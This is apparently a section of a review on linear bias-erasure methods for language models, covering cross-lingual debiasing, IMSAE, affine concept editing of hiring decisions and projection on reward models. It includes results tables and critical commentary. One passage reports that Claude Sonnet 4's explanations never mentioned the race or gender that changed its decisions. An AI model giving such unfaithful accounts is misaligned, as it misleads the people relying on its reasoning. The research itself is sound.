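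The table gives the distance from the ideal CrowS-Pairs score of 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion. All directions come from English Wikipedia text. "Original" means the researchers projected the model's own vectors, and "shared" means they projected the codes.

| Test language | Uncorrected | INLP, original | INLP, shared | SentenceDebias, original | SentenceDebias, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
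| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

In the original space, English directions had almost no effect on the other three languages. In the shared space, they roughly halved the average distance from 50%. English was not always the best source of directions, and neither was the language being tested. When a model's score started close to 50%, the correction sometimes overshot and made the score worse.

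The improvement in the shared space may not come entirely from removing bias. The autoencoder compresses a vector of several thousand numbers into 128, and any damage to the model would also move its score towards 50%. The paper gives no scores for the autoencoder without any projection, which would separate the two effects. Each test sample also has only 40 sentence pairs, so a model choosing at random would miss 50% by about six points on average, and several of the corrected scores miss it by a similar amount. On three GLUE tasks, performance changed by at most 1.3 points, but those tasks don't measure how well the model predicts text.

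### Erasing an attribute across several languages

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) extends SAL, which removes the directions along which representations covary most with an attribute. The paper's method, IMSAE, applies SAL repeatedly to different groups of languages. It first pools all available languages and removes the directions it finds, then does the same for smaller groups, starting each time from the vectors produced by the previous step.

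Pooling once would not be enough, because the gender differences in the two languages can partly cancel. Suppose the male and female averages differ by $(2, 1, 0)$ in English and by $(2, -1, 0)$ in French. With equal amounts of text, the pooled difference is $(2, 0, 0)$, and removing it deletes only the first coordinate. English still has a gender difference of $(0, 1, 0)$, and French has one of $(0, -1, 0)$. A second step on English alone deletes the second coordinate, which removes the remaining difference in both languages.

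These two steps would also remove a German difference of $(1, 3, 0)$, although they used no German text. Shao and colleagues assume that languages are related in roughly this way, with each language's representations combining a few patterns that all languages share. If the German difference were $(1, 3, 1)$, the third coordinate would remain.

They tested the method on a multilingual version of Bias in Bios. The table gives the TPR gap in percentage points, with a classifier trained on each model's last-layer vectors:

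| | Uncorrected | SAL, English directions | SAL, same language | IMSAE, other languages only | IMSAE, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, German | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Multilingual BERT, French | 22.8 | 22.0 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 26.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 25.0 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B, German | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
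| Mistral 7B, French | 23.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.0 |

Averaged over the six rows, directions from the target language reduced the gap from 24.8 to 21.5. English directions alone reduced it to 23.8, and IMSAE without the target language did no better, at 23.9. INLP and SentenceDebias with English directions reduced it to 24.4 and 24.1. Adding other languages to the target language didn't help on average. So most of the benefit on this task seems to require labelled text in the target language.

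IMSAE did better on hate speech, where Shao and colleagues tested race, gender, age and country with multilingual BERT. Without any data in the target language, it reduced the gap in 11 of 18 cases, some by a lot. The race gap in Spanish fell from 10.2 to 1.0. But the race gap in Portuguese rose from 1.0 to 6.0, and the gender gap shrank in only two of five languages. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences in how languages mark grammatical gender. The Portuguese results are also noisy, since only about 800 tweets were available for training and a fraction of that for testing.

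On Stack Exchange posts, the task was to predict helpfulness without favouring users with a high reputation. For Llama 3.1, directions from English and Russian cut the gap between high- and low-reputation users in Portuguese from 22.4 to 9.3, almost as far as Portuguese directions did. They also cut accuracy from 82.6% to 64.5%. Users earn reputation largely through upvotes, which also define helpfulness here, so removing information about reputation removes much of the information about helpfulness. For Russian, directions from the other two languages changed almost nothing. Shao and colleagues suggest that Russian's script, case system and word order may be too different from those of English and Portuguese.

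All these experiments fit the directions on text with attribute labels, of the same kind as the task's text. They test transfer between languages but not between tasks.

### How context changes hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) test transfer to a different kind of text by asking chat models whether to interview a job candidate. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed only the name and pronouns, so that each CV appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. They measured bias as the difference between the groups' interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

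With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Biases in favour of women also appeared but were generally smaller.

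The bias was about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, and it also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir, so those passages may not explain the direction of the bias.

Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made the racial difference smaller, but the difference returned, at about 5 to 8 points, when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

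### Setting a component to a neutral value

To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used a simpler dataset from an earlier study. It consists of 116 scenario templates, each about a paragraph long and written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring or lending. For each attribute and each layer, they averaged the model's vectors over all tokens in the texts for each group. Write $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the two averages, such as those for White and Black people, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each coordinate. The direction $u$ is

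$$\frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + 0.0001}$$

rescaled to length one. The division is coordinate by coordinate, and it keeps a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the direction.

Ordinary projection, which Karvonen and Marks call ablation, sets the component along $u$ to zero. Affine concept editing instead sets the component of each vector $v$ to the midpoint between the two groups:

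$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

Suppose the component along $u$ is 7 for the White average and 5 for the Black average. Both edits give every text the same component, so the model can't use it to tell the groups apart. But ablation sets it to 0, a value the model may never have encountered, while the affine edit sets it to 6. When $b = 0$, the two edits are the same.

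In early trials, ablation worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The Gemma-3 models have unusually large vectors, so setting a component to zero may move them much further.

Karvonen and Marks apply the affine edit for race and gender together, to every token in every layer. The edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, even on the texts used to fit it. For example, if the group averages differ by $(2, 1)$ and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives $(1, 2)$. Removing that direction leaves a difference of $(1.2, -0.6)$ between the averages. Guardedness would require removing the direction $(2, 1)$. The case for the method therefore depends on its measured effect on decisions.

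### What the edit did to bias and capability

The edit requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, calculated from their raw results and averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Arrows point from the value before the edit to the value after it.

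| | Simple prompt, no edit | Meta | General Motors, top 10% only | Meta, race signalled by college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

The last column is the hardest test of transfer. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. A race direction fitted on unrelated texts removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or region.

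The remaining bias was below 2.5% only on average, although Karvonen and Marks state that it was always below that level. With Meta's description, the edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 under another, which partly cancel in the average. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. Each interview rate covers about 222 decisions, so a two-point difference is only four or five candidates.

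The side effects varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Before → after, in % | MMLU accuracy | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |

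Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, the model invited 48% of the White candidates and 59% of the Black ones. Afterwards it invited 67% of both, so the edit must also have made it more lenient in general. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could adjust for this, but the directions evidently affect more than the comparison between groups.

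The paper reports no comparison with random directions, which earlier experiments on ELMo and BERT showed to be important. The closest evidence comes from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which averages the difference between a model's vectors for prompts that are identical except for using White or Black names. Steering a model with this average difference could turn approvals into denials. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group were much smaller and had much less effect when used for steering, so the effect depends on the contrast between groups rather than on any change of name.

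### How far a direction carries

Karvonen and Marks used a separate dataset to find the directions, partly because an earlier study had found that race subspaces transferred poorly between prompt formats. Their directions worked with three kinds of added context and two ways of signalling race. One possible reason is that their method edits every layer and every token, so later layers are less likely to use race information that one edit missed.

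Small changes to a prompt can affect how a model handles race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) asks models to predict people's demographics from their professions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of "White" predictions fell from 49.9% to 26% when the task format changed.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also fits directions on other texts and applies them to decisions. Its gender direction comes from stereotyped descriptions written by ChatGPT, and its race direction comes from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The method strengthens or weakens the gender and race signals in small steps to measure how much a model's decisions depend on them. An auditor could use this test before deciding whether an edit is worth making.

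### Reward models

Biases in a reward model can spread to the chat models that developers train with its scores. *One Bias After Another* tests projection on five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each bias, the researchers built two sets of answers that differ in one feature, such as length. They then took the final-layer vector at the last token and removed its component along the difference between the two sets' average vectors.

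Projection worked best on biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty. Four of the models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier bias towards length. A model from AllenAI preferred a correct maths answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was short, but only 56% of the time when it was long. After projection, these figures were 82% and 76%. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before projection and by almost nothing afterwards.

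The method reduced bias towards answers in a particular position in only some models. For DeBERTa on maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For the recent model with the highest overall accuracy, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6 points.

Projection failed on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. On the MMLU benchmark, it reduced the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%, but also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 83% to 37%. The direction captures agreement in general, so removing it removes both helpful and harmful agreement, which a linear classifier could barely distinguish in the model's vectors. The researchers also found that rewards depend slightly on how closely an answer's style resembles that of particular language models,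 and they consider this too entangled with content to fix by removing a single direction.

Projection barely reduced overall accuracy. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before projection, 69.3% after removing length or position, and 70.1% after removing uncertainty. No single model lost more than about two points.

The length direction came from maths answers, and its effect on the varied questions of RewardBench2 depended on the model. For DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers expected an increase because that model had penalised long maths answers, but on these questions it already gave longer answers higher rewards. This increase is an improvement only if the longer answers were better. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly finds that the most useful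 edits differ between datasets and reward models, which makes a single fixed edit less effective.

None of these are social biases. *One Bias After Another* gives fairness as an example of a complex concept that a linear correction may not fix, but it does not test any protected attribute. The sycophancy result suggests that projection works when the unwanted signal has its own direction, and does harm when that direction also carries something the model needs. The same condition could matter for gender or race.

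### What changed since the BERT-era methods

The newer experiments still subtract a component along an estimated direction. They differ from most of the earlier ones in the data, the place of the edit and the test:

| | Texts and labels for the directions | Where the edit acts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | General sentences, word list | Final sentence vector | Association tests, later classifiers |
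| INLP on Wikipedia | Wikipedia sentences, word list | Last layer | Stereotype benchmarks, later classifiers |
| Shared cross-lingual space | Wikipedia in one language, word list | Last layer, through an autoencoder | Stereotype benchmark in four languages |
| IMSAE | Task texts, attribute labels | Last layer | Same task, often in another language |
| Affine editing | Invented decision scenarios, known race and gender | Every layer and token | Screening of real CVs |
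| Reward-model projection | Constructed answers, known feature | Last layer, last token | Other questions and benchmarks |

The hiring experiment is the strongest evidence here that a direction fitted elsewhere can change a realistic decision. Fitting the direction requires no CVs and no record of good hiring decisions, so the method is task-agnostic in the sense used here. But the invented scenarios used for fitting include hiring and other decisions about people, so they are much closer to CV screening than Wikipedia sentences are. Fitting the same edit on Wikipedia sentences and applying it to the same CVs would test how much this matters.

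The other important difference from most of the BERT experiments is that no training follows the edit. The model's later layers produce the decision with their original weights.

Outsiders can measure a closed model's bias by varying the names on a CV, but only a company with access to the model's activations can apply the edit. Each model also needs its own directions, because vectors in different models can have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the same coordinate doesn't have the same meaning in each model. Refitting the directions only requires running the new model on at most a few thousand short texts, so the main work is checking the result again.

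Hiring bias varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models as CV screeners, using over 24,000 paired job postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61, and one from 2026 showed no significant difference. Setting both groups to a midpoint doesn't require knowing which group a model favours, so the same procedure could apply to the 2023 and 2024 models. The audit found no significant bias to correct in the 2026 model, but one might still appear with a particular company's description or a stricter hiring target.
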